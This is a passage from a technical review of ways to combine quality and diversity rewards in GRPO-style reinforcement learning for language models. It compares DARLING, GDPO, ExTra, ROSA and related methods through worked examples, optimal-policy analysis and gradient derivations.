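| Gated, mean-centring only | 0, 0 | −0.017, +0.050 |
| Additive, each reward normalised separately | −0.058, +0.173 | −0.058, +0.173 |
| Gated bonus added after normalising quality | 0, 0 | +0.033, +0.100 |
| Normalised quality multiplied by a rarity factor | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

λ drops out only in the first two rows. The last row has no λ, but a group whose members all have equal quality has no effect there because its normalised quality is 0.

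### DARLING without spread division

The simplest repair is to remove the division, as DARLING does. Li and colleagues justify this by treating a reward model's score as the response's true quality plus a random error. Dividing by the spread gives every prompt's scores the same total variation. If the responses to a prompt are nearly equal in quality, most of the variation in their scores is error, and the division enlarges that error until it counts as much as a real difference on another prompt. Division is therefore useful when the scores are reliable but harmful when they are noisy and close together.

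They tested this on the 8B Llama model by training each version with and without the division.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, with / without | ArenaHard creative writing, with / without | Distinct answers, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% / 52.6% | 61.1% / 68.1% | 2.08 / 2.28 |
| Quality × 4-gram diversity | 48.5% / 53.8% | 65.3% / 71.9% | 2.79 / 3.59 |
| DARLING | 51.6% / 55.2% | 69.7% / 68.8% | 3.35 / 5.49 |

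Removing the division by the spread raised DARLING's number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49, compared with a gain of 0.20 under quality alone. The noise argument doesn't fully explain why diversity benefits so much. One possible reason is that when all eight responses already differ, every D is 1 and the products vary only with the reward model's scores. Dividing by the spread gives such a group as much weight as one in which seven responses match, though only the second group provides much signal about diversity.

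DARLING's main results on instruction following compare it with a quality-only baseline that kept the division. Removing the division from the baseline accounts for 3.8 points of DARLING's 6.4-point lead on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points of its 7.7-point lead on ArenaHard creative writing. Most of the quality improvement on these two tests therefore came from dropping the division, which has nothing to do with diversity. The improvement in variety is still large, with 5.49 distinct answers against 2.28.

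In mathematics, the division made almost no difference. A 4B model trained with GRPO had an average pass@1 of 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it, and its pass@128 was 53.4% in both cases. Li and colleagues attribute this to the checker's rewards, which are either 0 or 1 and contain no noise.

However, the maths test rewarded only quality. Without a diversity reward, groups whose answers are all right or all wrong have no effect with or without the division, so the test could not detect the cancellation of λ. It therefore doesn't show that the division is harmless when a diversity reward is added.

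### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, keep the division but change the order. Their method normalises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and then adds them. For quality and diversity, this would be

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) + λ × (Dᵢ − mean(D)) / std(D)

A final step normalises the totals across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable when a designer adds more rewards. When all responses in a group have equal quality, the quality term is 0 and the diversity term is proportional to λ, so lowering λ weakens the push towards diversity, unlike in standard GRPO.

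The usual argument for normalising each reward before summing is that it keeps the rewards distinct. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn music into programs, warns that if the rewards are summed first, the one with the highest variance can dominate despite the intended weights. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for image captions, proves that if the rest of the group is unchanged, summing first gives a response the same advantage for any two sets of scores with the same weighted total. Normalising each reward separately can give those two sets different advantages.

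Normalising the rewards separately isn't always better. A designer who sets λ in a sum has decided how much diversity makes up for a loss of quality, so equal totals should arguably get equal advantages. Separate normalisation also doesn't remove a direct conflict between the rewards. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They say their method would produce non-zero advantages here, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel at equal weights. Quality and diversity conflict in the same way when two responses give the same correct answer and the third gives a wrong one.

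Dividing D by its own spread can also exaggerate small differences. If the diversity scores from an embedding model all lie between 0.05 and 0.07, normalisation gives their differences as much weight as if the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues' warning about noise then applies to the diversity score. The ungated version also still rewards unusual mistakes in groups where every answer is wrong, although λ now limits the size of that reward.

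Liu and colleagues tested their method on rewards for format, length and bug-free code, not diversity. In one experiment, a small model learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without spread division | 29.3% | 0% |
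| Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division helped DARLING but completely prevented this model from learning the format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, but the loss of the enlargement may also have contributed. When all the responses to a prompt were equally correct, dividing by the spread would have enlarged their differences in format, which was useful here. Without the division, the format reward had to compete with a correctness reward whose range was six times as wide. A designer who removes the division may therefore need to check that smaller rewards still have an effect.

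A second experiment compared weights with gates. The model worked on maths problems and earned a length reward for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens, which was much easier than answering correctly. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses ran over the limit. The same thing happened with separate normalisation, so cancellation can't be the whole reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the model pursues the easier reward unless its weight is very small.

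Giving the length reward only to correct responses worked better. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Diversity, like brevity, is easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems, so this result supports combining separate normalisation with a gate.

The nearest test with diversity is DARLING's standardised sum, which produced almost as many distinct answers as the product.

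### ExTra adds the bonus afterwards

ExTra normalises only the quality reward and then adds a gated bonus:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) + γbᵢ

The first term is 0 if all the quality rewards are equal. The novelty score bᵢ is 0 for a wrong response. For a correct one it is

bᵢ = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any other correct response in the comparison set)

The comparison set contains the other correct responses in the group and the six most recent correct responses to the same prompt from earlier in training. A response whose method is new to the group therefore gets little diversity reward if one of those six earlier responses used the same method. Two correct responses that share a new method also get little, because each is close to the other.

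In the six-response group, suppose that two solutions have similarity 1 if they use the same method and 0 otherwise, and that method B is not in the memory. Each method-A response has b = 0. With γ = 1, the advantages are +0.71 for each method-A response, +1.71 for the method-B response and −1.41 for each wrong response.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues explain why they don't add the bonus before normalising. Mean-centring would remove any bonus that all the responses share, and differences in novelty would change the standard deviation, which could shrink the effect of correctness. They argue this from the formula and don't report a run that adds the bonus before normalising.

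In a group with both right and wrong answers, the gap between them may shrink only slightly. In the six-response group, the normalised gap between a right and a wrong answer is 2.12 under quality alone. Adding the gated bonus λD before normalisation, with λ = 1, reduces the gap between a method-A response and a wrong one to 1.97. The stronger reason for ExTra's order is that γ still controls the size of the bonus when every response is correct.

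A second appendix checks the sign of the advantages under a binary checker:

- In a mixed group, a correct response always ranks above a wrong one, whatever the value of γ.
- In an all-correct group, novelty is the only source of differences.
- In an all-wrong group, every advantage is 0.

For mixed groups, the formula also gives the stronger guarantee that no correct response gets a negative advantage, because correct responses start with a positive advantage and the bonus can only raise it. The gated scheme that adds λD before normalisation doesn't guarantee this.

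ExTra's bonus is never negative, and the method doesn't subtract the average bonus, so no response in an all-correct group gets a negative advantage. A common answer can still lose probability, because probabilities must add up to 1 and reinforcing a rarer answer more strongly takes probability from the others. Hu and colleagues rightly describe their analysis as a sanity check on the construction, not a guarantee of diversity.

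They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 250 steps with six responses per problem and averaged the results over six maths tests.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Continuing from partial solutions only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Full ExTra | 52.0% | 73.2% |

The novelty bonus alone added 4.0 points to pass@1 and 4.2 to pass@16, which is most of the full method's gain. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, full ExTra improved pass@1 by only 1.0 point and pass@16 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues did not report results for the novelty bonus alone on that model.

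They also varied γ in the full method. Pass@16 was 65.2% without the bonus, 68.2% at γ = 0.5, 73.2% at γ = 1 and 60.9% at γ = 5. Pass@1 was 48.0% without the bonus and 41.6% at γ = 5. The heaviest weight lowered both scores even though the bonus could never favour a wrong answer over a right one. Getting the signs right doesn't stop the bonus from dominating the update or from rewarding useless differences between correct solutions.

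Replacing embeddings with 4-grams as ExTra's novelty measure lowered pass@16 from 73.2% to 68.2%, but pass@1 only from 52.0% to 51.0%. Both figures were still higher than without a novelty bonus, whereas in DARLING's maths experiment a 4-gram score reduced pass@1. ExTra's placement of the bonus may help explain this difference, but the models and the rest of the training also differed. Embeddings added about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with 37 for 4-grams.

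### Reweighting or skipping groups

A designer can also multiply the advantage itself by a measure of rarity. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, ask a larger language model to sort the eight responses to a problem into clusters that use the same strategy. They then compute

Aᵢ = (1 / fᵢ^α) × (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where fᵢ is the number of responses in the same cluster, including response i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly rarity counts. At α = 0 this is ordinary GRPO. In the six-response group at α = 1, each of the three method-A responses gets +0.24 and the method-B response gets +0.71, so the two methods receive equal total pushes. The two wrong responses keep their full penalty of −1.41, because each is alone in its cluster.

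If several responses make the same mistake, the formula reduces the penalty on each of them, so a response with an unusual mistake is penalised more than one with a common mistake, as in DS-GRPO. With a checker, this affects only wrong answers. With a reward model, an acceptable response can fall below the group's average, and the formula then penalises it more for being original. The ordinary product has the same fault when scores are negative.

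The gains are uneven. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUC@64 (the average height of the pass@k curve from one to 64 attempts) rose from 0.116 with GRPO to 0.160 on AIME, but only from 0.560 to 0.564 on medical cases. No baseline applies the same rarity factor before normalisation, so the results don't show how much applying it afterwards contributed.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) applies its rarity factor before normalisation but skips any group whose responses are all right or all wrong. The method ranks a model's 32 attempts to prove each theorem in Lean by their probability under the model. A wrong proof earns 0, and a correct one earns from about 0.75 if it is the most probable attempt to 1 if it is the least probable. If training did not skip groups of 32 correct proofs, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would turn that narrow range into advantages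 from about −1.7 to +1.7.

Skipping these groups does not guarantee that correctness determines the direction of the update for every sample, although they say it does. If wrong proofs are spread evenly through the ranking, the most probable correct proofs receive a below-average reward once more than about six in seven attempts succeed. Training then makes those proofs less likely, even though the group also contains wrong proofs.

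During one pass through 9,600 theorems, the model solved 8,065 with the rarity factor and 8,008 without it. Both runs used the same KL penalty and two rounds of updates per batch. Plain GRPO, with a weaker KL penalty and one round of updates, solved 7,860, so the other changes accounted for much of the improvement over that baseline. The rarity factor raised pass@N at large N but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2.

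Skipping groups and multiplying the normalised advantage both prevent small rarity differences from driving updates on all-wrong groups. But they also leave out all-correct groups, where the model has nearly mastered the problem and may be using only one method. ExTra still rewards a rarer solution in these groups, and the designer can control the size of the bonus.

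## Which policies does each combined reward rank highest?

The comparisons so far have been between responses in one group. But training changes the model's policy, meaning its probabilities over answers, so it also matters which policy would earn the highest average reward over all the groups it might produce. A scheme can rank right answers above wrong ones in every group and still give the highest average reward to a policy that is often wrong.

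With an equivalence judge, an answer that the policy gives with probability p has an expected diversity score of 1 − p, whatever the size of the group. Write q for the policy's accuracy, the total probability of its correct answers. The expected reward per response is then:

- **Additive:** q + λ × (the sum of p(1 − p) over all answers)
- **Multiplicative:** the sum of p(1 − p) over the correct answers
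- **Gated:** q + λ × (the sum of p(1 − p) over the correct answers)

### Two correct answers and one wrong one

The table applies these formulas to a prompt with two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Accuracy | Multiplicative | Additive, λ = 1 | Gated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 100% | 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 100% | 0.180 | 1.180 | 1.180 |
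| 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 67% | 0.444 | 1.333 | 1.111 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 50% | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.750 |

All three schemes rank the even split between the correct answers highest, as a designer would want. But the product ranks a policy that is never wrong below two that sometimes are. The policy that splits 0.9 and 0.1 between the correct answers scores only 0.18, while one that gives each answer a third of the time, and so is wrong a third of the time, scores 0.444. The policy that is wrong half the time also scores higher than 0.18.

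Adding with λ = 1 also ranks the one-third policy above the 0.9 and 0.1 split, which is never wrong. The order reverses when λ falls below about 0.68. Gating ranks the 0.9 and 0.1 split higher until λ exceeds 1.26.

Multiplying also barely penalises small losses of accuracy here. If the model splits its correct responses evenly between A and B but is wrong 10% of the time, its score falls by 1%, from 0.5 to 0.495. If it split them evenly among ten correct answers, the same loss of accuracy would lower its score by 9%.

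### When the best policy makes mistakes

On a prompt with a single correct answer, the expected product is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model is right. This peaks at 0.25 when p = 1/2 and falls to 0 when the model is always right. A model that is right 99% of the time gets the same score as one that is right 1% of the time. Each extra correct response earns a reward but lowers the diversity score of the other correct responses, and when p is above 1/2, the loss is larger than the gain.

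This doesn't happen when there are two or more correct answers. The best policy then gives each of the m correct answers with probability 1/m, which is at most one half, and scores 1 − 1/m.

For the additive scheme, we can find the limit on λ by moving a little probability from a correct answer to a wrong one. Increasing the probability of an answer changes its diversity term, λp(1 − p), at a rate of λ(1 − 2p). A correct answer also adds 1 for accuracy. When the model divides its responses evenly among m correct answers, extra probability on one of them is therefore worth 1 + λ(1 − 2/m). On a wrong answer that the model never gives, p = 0 and extra probability is worth λ. The best policy includes wrong answers when

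λ > 1 + λ − 2λ/m, which simplifies to λ > m/2.

This is half of m, the value λ must exceed for a new wrong response to outrank a correct one within a group. Comparing two responses leaves out how giving an answer more often also lowers the diversity scores of its existing copies.

With one correct answer, λ = 1 is therefore too high. A model that is always right scores 1. A model that is right half the time and spreads its other answers over many different mistakes scores about 0.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for diversity, or 1.25 in total. With m correct answers and a very large number of possible mistakes, the best policy's accuracy is m/(2λ) whenever λ is above the limit.

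A gate solves this problem at any weight for prompts with several correct answers. When there is only one correct answer, a policy that gives it with probability p gets a gated score of p + λp(1 − p). If λ is greater than 1, that score is highest at p = (1 + λ)/(2λ). At λ = 5, the weight that balanced the two methods in the six-response group, the highest-scoring policy is right only 60% of the time. Wrong responses earn nothing, but they make correct responses rarer, so each correct response earns more. GRPO may not move a model towards such a policy, because its update doesn't follow these scores exactly.

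### The critique by GX-Chen and colleagues

GX-Chen and colleagues object that some diversity bonuses give the highest score to a policy that produces wrong answers, and that some rank imperfect policies badly even though their best policy is sound. They simulated both problems in a setting with two correct answers and one wrong one. For each of about 5,000 policies, they repeatedly drew four responses and averaged the scores over up to 100,000 draws.

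They found that DARLING's product can rank a fully correct policy highest but misorders the policies below it. In their example in the table, an even split between a right and a wrong answer ranks above a policy that nearly always gives that right answer. They also calculated that if k of n responses give the same correct answer and the rest are wrong, the products add up to k(n − k)/(n − 1). In a group of eight, the total is 2.29 with four correct responses, 1 with seven and 0 with eight. Their simulation had two correct answers, so it didn't show that the highest-ranked policy gives some wrong answers when there is only one correct answer.

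The objection to set-level products is more serious. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score that multiplies the average quality of a set of responses by the diversity of the whole set. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models, measuring diversity as the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of responses. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the best policy under this score sometimes gives the wrong answer.

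The effect is small in their example. With sets of four, an even split between the two correct answers scores 0.469, while a policy that is wrong 7% of the time and otherwise splits evenly scores 0.475. The effect is larger when a prompt has one correct answer and a great many possible mistakes, because the best policy is then right only two thirds of the time.

The problem is that the score can rank a set with some mistakes above a repetitive set of correct answers. Four copies of one correct answer score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, while three copies and one mistake score 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation, that the score favours diverse sets of incorrect answers over repetitive sets of correct ones, isn't quite right, because a set with no correct answers scores 0.

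Their complaint about tuning added bonuses is that if the weight is too large, the best policy has low accuracy, and if it is too small, training may not produce any diversity. The formulas support the first claim. The second is about learning rather than ranking, because any positive λ below m/2 makes the even split the best policy. But with λ = 0.01, the even split scores 1.005 and the 0.9/0.1 split scores 1.002, a difference that noise in training could easily hide.

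### How much reordering is acceptable?

A score that changes smoothly with a policy's probabilities can't reward diversity and also always rank the more accurate policy higher. Suppose it ranks an even split between two correct answers above a lopsided split between the same answers. Then it must also rank an even split with a very small chance of error above the lopsided split, even though the lopsided split is never wrong. The designer therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for diversity.

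If any correct answer counts as a success, pass@k on a single prompt depends only on accuracy, so the policy that is never wrong scores highest, however unevenly it spreads its probability over the correct answers. Giving up accuracy for variety is therefore worthwhile only if the variety helps the model solve other problems or gives users several correct answers to choose from.

A weaker but more useful test is that moving probability from a wrong answer to a correct one should never lower the score. The table gives the conditions under which each combined reward passes this test, and those under which it has a best policy that is always correct. In the table, m is the number of correct answers.

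| Scheme | Best policy is always correct | Replacing wrong answers with correct ones never lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | λ is at most m/2 | λ is at most 1/2 |
| Multiplicative | m is at least 2 | No guarantee |
| Gated | m is at least 2, or λ is at most 1 | λ is at most 1 |

The product fails the weaker test when a correct answer's probability exceeds one half. A gate with a weight of 1 or less passes both tests for every number of correct answers. The additive scheme is guaranteed to do so only if its weight is 1/2 or less.

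### The case for rewarding unsuccessful attempts

Orney and colleagues accept rewarding unusual mistakes because they want training to encourage a new strategy before it works. They give the example of a programmer who tries dynamic programming, which solves a problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones. The first attempts may fail the tests, but the approach could eventually scale better than an exhaustive search. Their method can make a wrong response more probable if the sets that contain it have both high average quality and high diversity.

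Hamid and colleagues prove that once a successful action is probable enough, their score no longer rewards the model for concentrating further on it. They present this as protection against collapse, which it is when a prompt has several good answers. But when only one answer is correct, the same property keeps the model from becoming fully reliable.

Their results show that training on a score can produce a better model even when the policy that score ranks highest is imperfect. In each of five navigation tasks in small grid worlds, the set-level product had a higher success rate than two standard methods, beating the better one by 1.6 to 23.4 points. The tasks suited the method because they rewarded only rare successes and needed a lot of exploration.

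Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems, with eight responses per problem. They report that the set-level method improved pass@k by up to 20% on the test sets. Plain GRPO and a version with an added diversity bonus both did worse than the untrained model from as few as 32 attempts. The added bonus used the same judge as the set-level method to group responses by strategy, so a better judge can't explain the difference between them. On synthetic tasks with unlimited valid strategies, the set-level method found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. It also kept a wider range of mistakes, as expected from its score.

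### ROSA scores a set by its best member

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to get diversity from uncertainty about the reward instead of from a bonus. If several answers could be the one a user wants, a model that always gives the same answer will sometimes fail completely. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), works as follows:

1. The designer supplies several reward functions, with a probability for each.
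2. The model writes n responses to a prompt.
3. Each reward function scores all n responses, and the set receives the highest of those scores.
4. The set's total score is the average of these maximums, weighted by the probabilities of the reward functions.

ROSA needs both the maximum and the range of reward functions to make varied answers optimal. With a single reward function, a model can get the highest score by always giving the same best answer. If the average replaces the maximum, ROSA becomes ordinary training on the average reward. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ReMax, an earlier method for improving exploration, already used this combination and had an optimal policy that varied its answers.

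For a prompt with m correct answers, suppose that each reward function gives 1 to one of them and 0 to everything else, and that all the functions are equally likely. A set of n responses includes an answer of probability p with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected score is

(1/m) × (the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over the correct answers)

Raising the probability of a correct answer never lowers this score, and it helps more when the answer is rare. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for any n of at least 2, the unique best policy is never wrong and gives each of the m correct answers with probability 1/m. Lochab and colleagues also argue, for two different reasons, that a policy should spread probability evenly over correct answers.

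The set size still affects how fast the model learns. If n is much larger than m, nearly every set already contains every correct answer, so the score hardly changes as the policy approaches the best one. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest keeping n below 2m when the number of correct answers is known.

### What ROSA does to one group

A response's credit is how much the set's score would fall without it. In the six-response group, suppose one reward function rewards method A and the other rewards method B. Removing one of the three method-A responses doesn't change the score, because two others remain. Removing the method-B response eliminates the whole reward from one of the two functions, so that response gets +0.5 and the other five get 0.

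This signal disappears once every correct answer appears at least twice in the group, even if some responses are still wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore also test a softer version, which replaces the maximum with an average weighted toward higher scores. In the six-response group, each method-A response then gets +0.017, the method-B response +0.140 and each wrong response −0.062.

### Does ROSA rank imperfect policies correctly?

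GX-Chen and colleagues claim that ROSA, unlike diversity bonuses, ranks imperfect policies correctly by their rewards. Their formula contradicts a strict reading of this claim. With sets of four, the size they used in the simulations, the policy that gives A, B and C a third of the time each scores 0.802, while the never-wrong split of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.672. ROSA therefore ranks the never-wrong policy lower, as the product does. With sets of two, the never-wrong policy ranks higher, scoring 0.590 against 0.556.

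ROSA does pass the weaker test, since replacing a wrong answer with a correct one never lowers its score. But so does a gate with λ at or below 1. In fact, the two can be the same. With sets of two, each correct answer contributes

1 − (1 − p)² = p + p(1 − p),

which is its contribution to the gated score at λ = 1. The only difference is the constant factor 1/m.

In a second theorem, which also covers gates, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the even spread is still optimal if the maximum is replaced by any function that increases with the number of successful responses, but by less for each additional one. A gated bonus with λ between 0 and 1 has this shape. The product does not, because its total falls once more than half the responses give the same correct answer. If the goal is to cover several correct answers evenly, a checker combined with an equivalence judge and a modest gated bonus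 would therefore have the same best policy as ROSA.

ROSA is more useful when some answers should be more common than others. Suppose 80% of users want one answer and 20% want another. With n = 2, the best policy gives the answers 80% and 20% of the time. With n = 4, the split becomes 61% and 39%, because a larger set is likely to include the popular answer even if the model gives it less often. Even with n = 2, the proportions don't always match the weights. If three answers have weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, the best policy never gives the third. A designer who wants particular proportions has to choose the weights and the set size together.

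### Competing preferences and answer lengths

The simplest experiment used a very small model that reads three integers and writes five more. One reward function gave +1 if all five had the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other was its negative. The model trained for 2,048 steps with 16 responses per prompt.

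Averaging the two functions gives every response a reward of 0, so ordinary training taught the model nothing. Multiplying that average by a diversity score also gives 0, so it didn't help either. ROSA reached about 50% accuracy with one attempt, as expected from an even split between the two preferences, and produced both kinds of answer as the number of attempts increased.

The result shows that averaging can destroy information, but the experiment was designed so that the baselines could not succeed. A designer who knew both preferences could instead have given a reward of 1 to any answer that satisfied either of them. That would have provided a quality reward to combine with a diversity bonus.

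The second experiment trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 7,500 maths problems for 10,000 steps, with eight responses per problem. Four equally likely reward functions each required a correct answer in a different length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training produced answers mostly in the 400 to 1,600 range, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with the same overall pass@k.

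A published example makes this variety look less useful. Asked to simplify (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, the trained model wrote one answer of 196 characters and another of 4,245. Both used the same steps, but the longer one repeated the calculation several times and added general remarks about the importance of imaginary numbers. The reward functions measured only length, and the model produced the longer answer by padding. The experiment also didn't compare ROSA with a diversity bonus, so it doesn't show whether ROSA was better than the simpler schemes.

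### Unreliable judges

ROSA can also represent uncertainty about which reward is right. In a toy problem with six reward functions weighted from 10% to 30%, ordinary training with little entropy regularisation settled on the most heavily weighted functions. Increasing the entropy regularisation covered more of the good answers but also many bad ones. ROSA covered the best answers for all six functions, roughly in proportion to their weights.

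GX-Chen and colleagues then gave Gemma 2 2B a panel of eight judges for each maths problem. Each judge gave 1 to a response that matched its target answer, but only six, three or one of the eight had the correct target, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA was more robust than both ordinary training and two methods that combine the judges cautiously. It also had higher pass@k on AIME 2025, which none of the models had trained on. The researchers report these comparisons as graphs, so the direction is clearer than the exact size.

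The two cautious methods were weak baselines in this setting. One used the lowest of the eight scores as the reward, which is 0 for a correct response if even one judge has the wrong target. The other subtracted the standard deviation of the scores from their average. If only three of the eight judges have the right target, a correct response gets 0.375 − 0.484 = −0.109, which is worse than the 0 for a response that matches no judge. Ordinary training on the average score is therefore the more informative comparison.

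The panel also suits ROSA because at least one judge always names the correct answer. If eight judges name eight different answers and the model gives each equally often, it is right 12.5% of the time but has a pass@8 of 66%. If all the judges made the same mistake, ROSA would give the model no incentive to produce the correct answer.

### Someone has to supply the reward functions

ROSA replaces the diversity score with a distribution of reward functions. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches need more information than the original reward. In their experiments, they wrote the parity rules, chose the length ranges and built the panel of judges. For an ordinary maths problem, rewarding each method separately would require a list of valid methods or a judge that can recognise them. An equivalence judge already does much the same thing.

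The same drawback appears in image generation. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) draws one of several reward axes at random and scores a set of images by the best one on that axis. Someone must first define the kinds of image the set should cover.

Some tasks come with suitable rewards that have several parts, such as the results of separate tests on a program. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) draws random weights for the parts and scores a set of candidates by its best member under each draw. If one program is fast and another uses little memory, they do best under different weights, so a set containing both scores higher. GX-Chen and colleagues identify this scoring as a special case of ROSA. On four tasks, the method matched or beat the strongest baseline when a search could choose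 the best of several candidates.

But the parts of the reward also limit which differences count. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that their score treats two responses as the same if they get identical results on every part. Two programs that pass every test with different algorithms therefore score no higher together than either does alone, whereas an equivalence judge that compares algorithms would count them as distinct.

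## Does the training update pursue the combined reward when samples affect each other?

A ranking of policies predicts the result of training only if each update moves the model towards higher-ranked policies. Ordinary policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, make each response more or less likely according to its own reward. That works when the reward is fixed, because making one answer more common doesn't change the rewards of other responses. But with a diversity score, each new copy of an answer also lowers the reward of the existing copies.

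Suppose the rewards are multiplied and the method-B response in the six-response group switches to method A. Its own reward falls by 0.6, from 1 to 0.4. The three existing method-A responses each fall from 0.6 to 0.4, losing another 0.6 together. The group's total reward therefore falls by 1.2, twice the drop in the switching response's own reward.

### The exact gradient for a group of two

Take two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, and let R₁ be the combined reward of y₁, which depends on both. The two are interchangeable, so the average reward per response is the expected value of R₁. Its exact gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that average fastest, is

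E[R₁ ∇log π(y₁)] + E[R₁ ∇log π(y₂)]

Here E is the average over random pairs, and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes response y more likely. The own-reward term, on the left, credits y₁ with its own reward. The cross term, on the right, credits y₂ with the reward of y₁. If R₁ did not depend on y₂, the cross term would average to zero and the own-reward term would be the whole gradient. GRPO credits each response only with its own reward, so it has no term that credits y₂ for its effect on the reward of y₁.

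### One correct answer under the product

Let p be the probability that the model gives the correct answer to a prompt that has only one. Under the product, y₁ earns 1 if it is right and y₂ is wrong, and 0 otherwise. ∇p denotes the direction that raises p.

- **Own-reward term:** (1 − p)∇p, because a right answer earns 1 whenever its partner is wrong.
- **Cross term:** −p∇p, because a right answer from y₂ removes the reward that y₁ would have earned with probability p.
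- **Exact gradient:** (1 − 2p)∇p, the sum of the two.

The exact gradient is zero at p = 1/2 and pushes the model back towards mistakes above that point, as the ranking of policies implies. The own-reward term keeps pushing towards the right answer until the model always gives it.

GRPO also subtracts the group's average reward. In a group of n responses, this changes the expected update to

[(1 − 1/n)(1 − p) + p/n]∇p

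which also always points towards the right answer. The table gives the number that multiplies ∇p in each case.

| Probability of the right answer | Exact gradient | Own-reward term | GRPO with mean-centring, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.80 | +0.90 | +0.80 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 90% | −0.80 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 99% | −0.98 | +0.01 | +0.13 |

The direction also holds within any single group. If k of the n responses are right, each right one earns (n − k)/(n − 1) and each wrong one earns 0, so a right answer never falls below the group's average. Learning is slow near the end, though. At 90% accuracy, the quality reward alone would give +0.875 instead of +0.20.

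### The group average is no longer an independent baseline

A baseline is a number that training subtracts from a reward to reduce noise. For rewards that depend on a set of responses, GX-Chen and colleagues give the general condition that the baseline for one response may be any function of the other responses but must not depend on the response itself. Subtracting the baseline then leaves the average update unchanged.

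GRPO's group average breaks this condition even with fixed rewards, because it includes the response's own reward. That reward makes up 1/n of the average in a group of n responses. The effect is trivial, since subtracting the average only shrinks the expected update by a fraction 1/n and doesn't change its direction.

With a diversity score, each response also affects the other rewards in the average. Subtracting the average therefore removes 1/n of the exact gradient from the own-reward term. The gradient and this term point in opposite directions when p is above 1/2, which is why the last column of the table is larger than the one before it.

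A baseline that averages only the other responses' rewards still depends on the response left out, because those rewards include distances to it. An independent baseline would require recomputing the others' diversity scores without that response.

### The score that GRPO climbs instead

GRPO's expected update doesn't climb the combined reward, but it climbs a related score. Under the product, a correct answer with probability p has an expected reward of 1 − p, which is the derivative of p − p²/2, or half of p + p(1 − p). Summed over correct answers, p + p(1 − p) gives accuracy plus variety among those answers, with equal weights, and the own-reward term climbs this total. The total equals the gated score at λ = 1. It differs from the product's score, which has no separate term for accuracy.

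The same calculation works for the other schemes. In the table, variety is the sum of p(1 − p) over all answers for the additive scheme and over correct answers for the other two. The weights are relative to accuracy.

| Scheme | Weight on variety in the combined reward | Weight GRPO follows, very large groups | Weight GRPO follows, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | λ | λ/2 | 0.43λ |
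| Multiplicative | Variety only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Gated | λ | λ/(2 + λ) | 3λ/(7 + 4λ) |

For the product and the gate, the weight that GRPO follows never exceeds 1 for any λ, so the policy that maximizes the score GRPO increases is one that always answers correctly. The product reward itself is highest for a model that is right half the time, and the gated reward at λ = 5 is highest for one that is right 60% of the time, but neither model is optimal under GRPO.

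The additive scheme also becomes safer. With groups of eight, the limit on λ rises from m/2 to about 1.17m, where m is the number of correct answers. However, the push for variety is weaker than the designer intended.

These results are derived from a simplified model, not measured. The model has one prompt, a perfect checker and equivalence judge, fresh samples, and no spread division, clipping or KL penalty. Adding spread division would change the weights in the table, but it could not reverse the direction in the single-answer case. Unlike this model, a real network shares its parameters across prompts.

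DARLING comes closest to these assumptions because it uses eight responses and does not divide by the spread. Its single-attempt accuracy in maths rose, which is consistent with the derivation but only a weak test of it, because many of the problems could be solved in more than one way. It is safe to conclude only that a policy's rank under a combined reward does not necessarily predict how GRPO will change the model.

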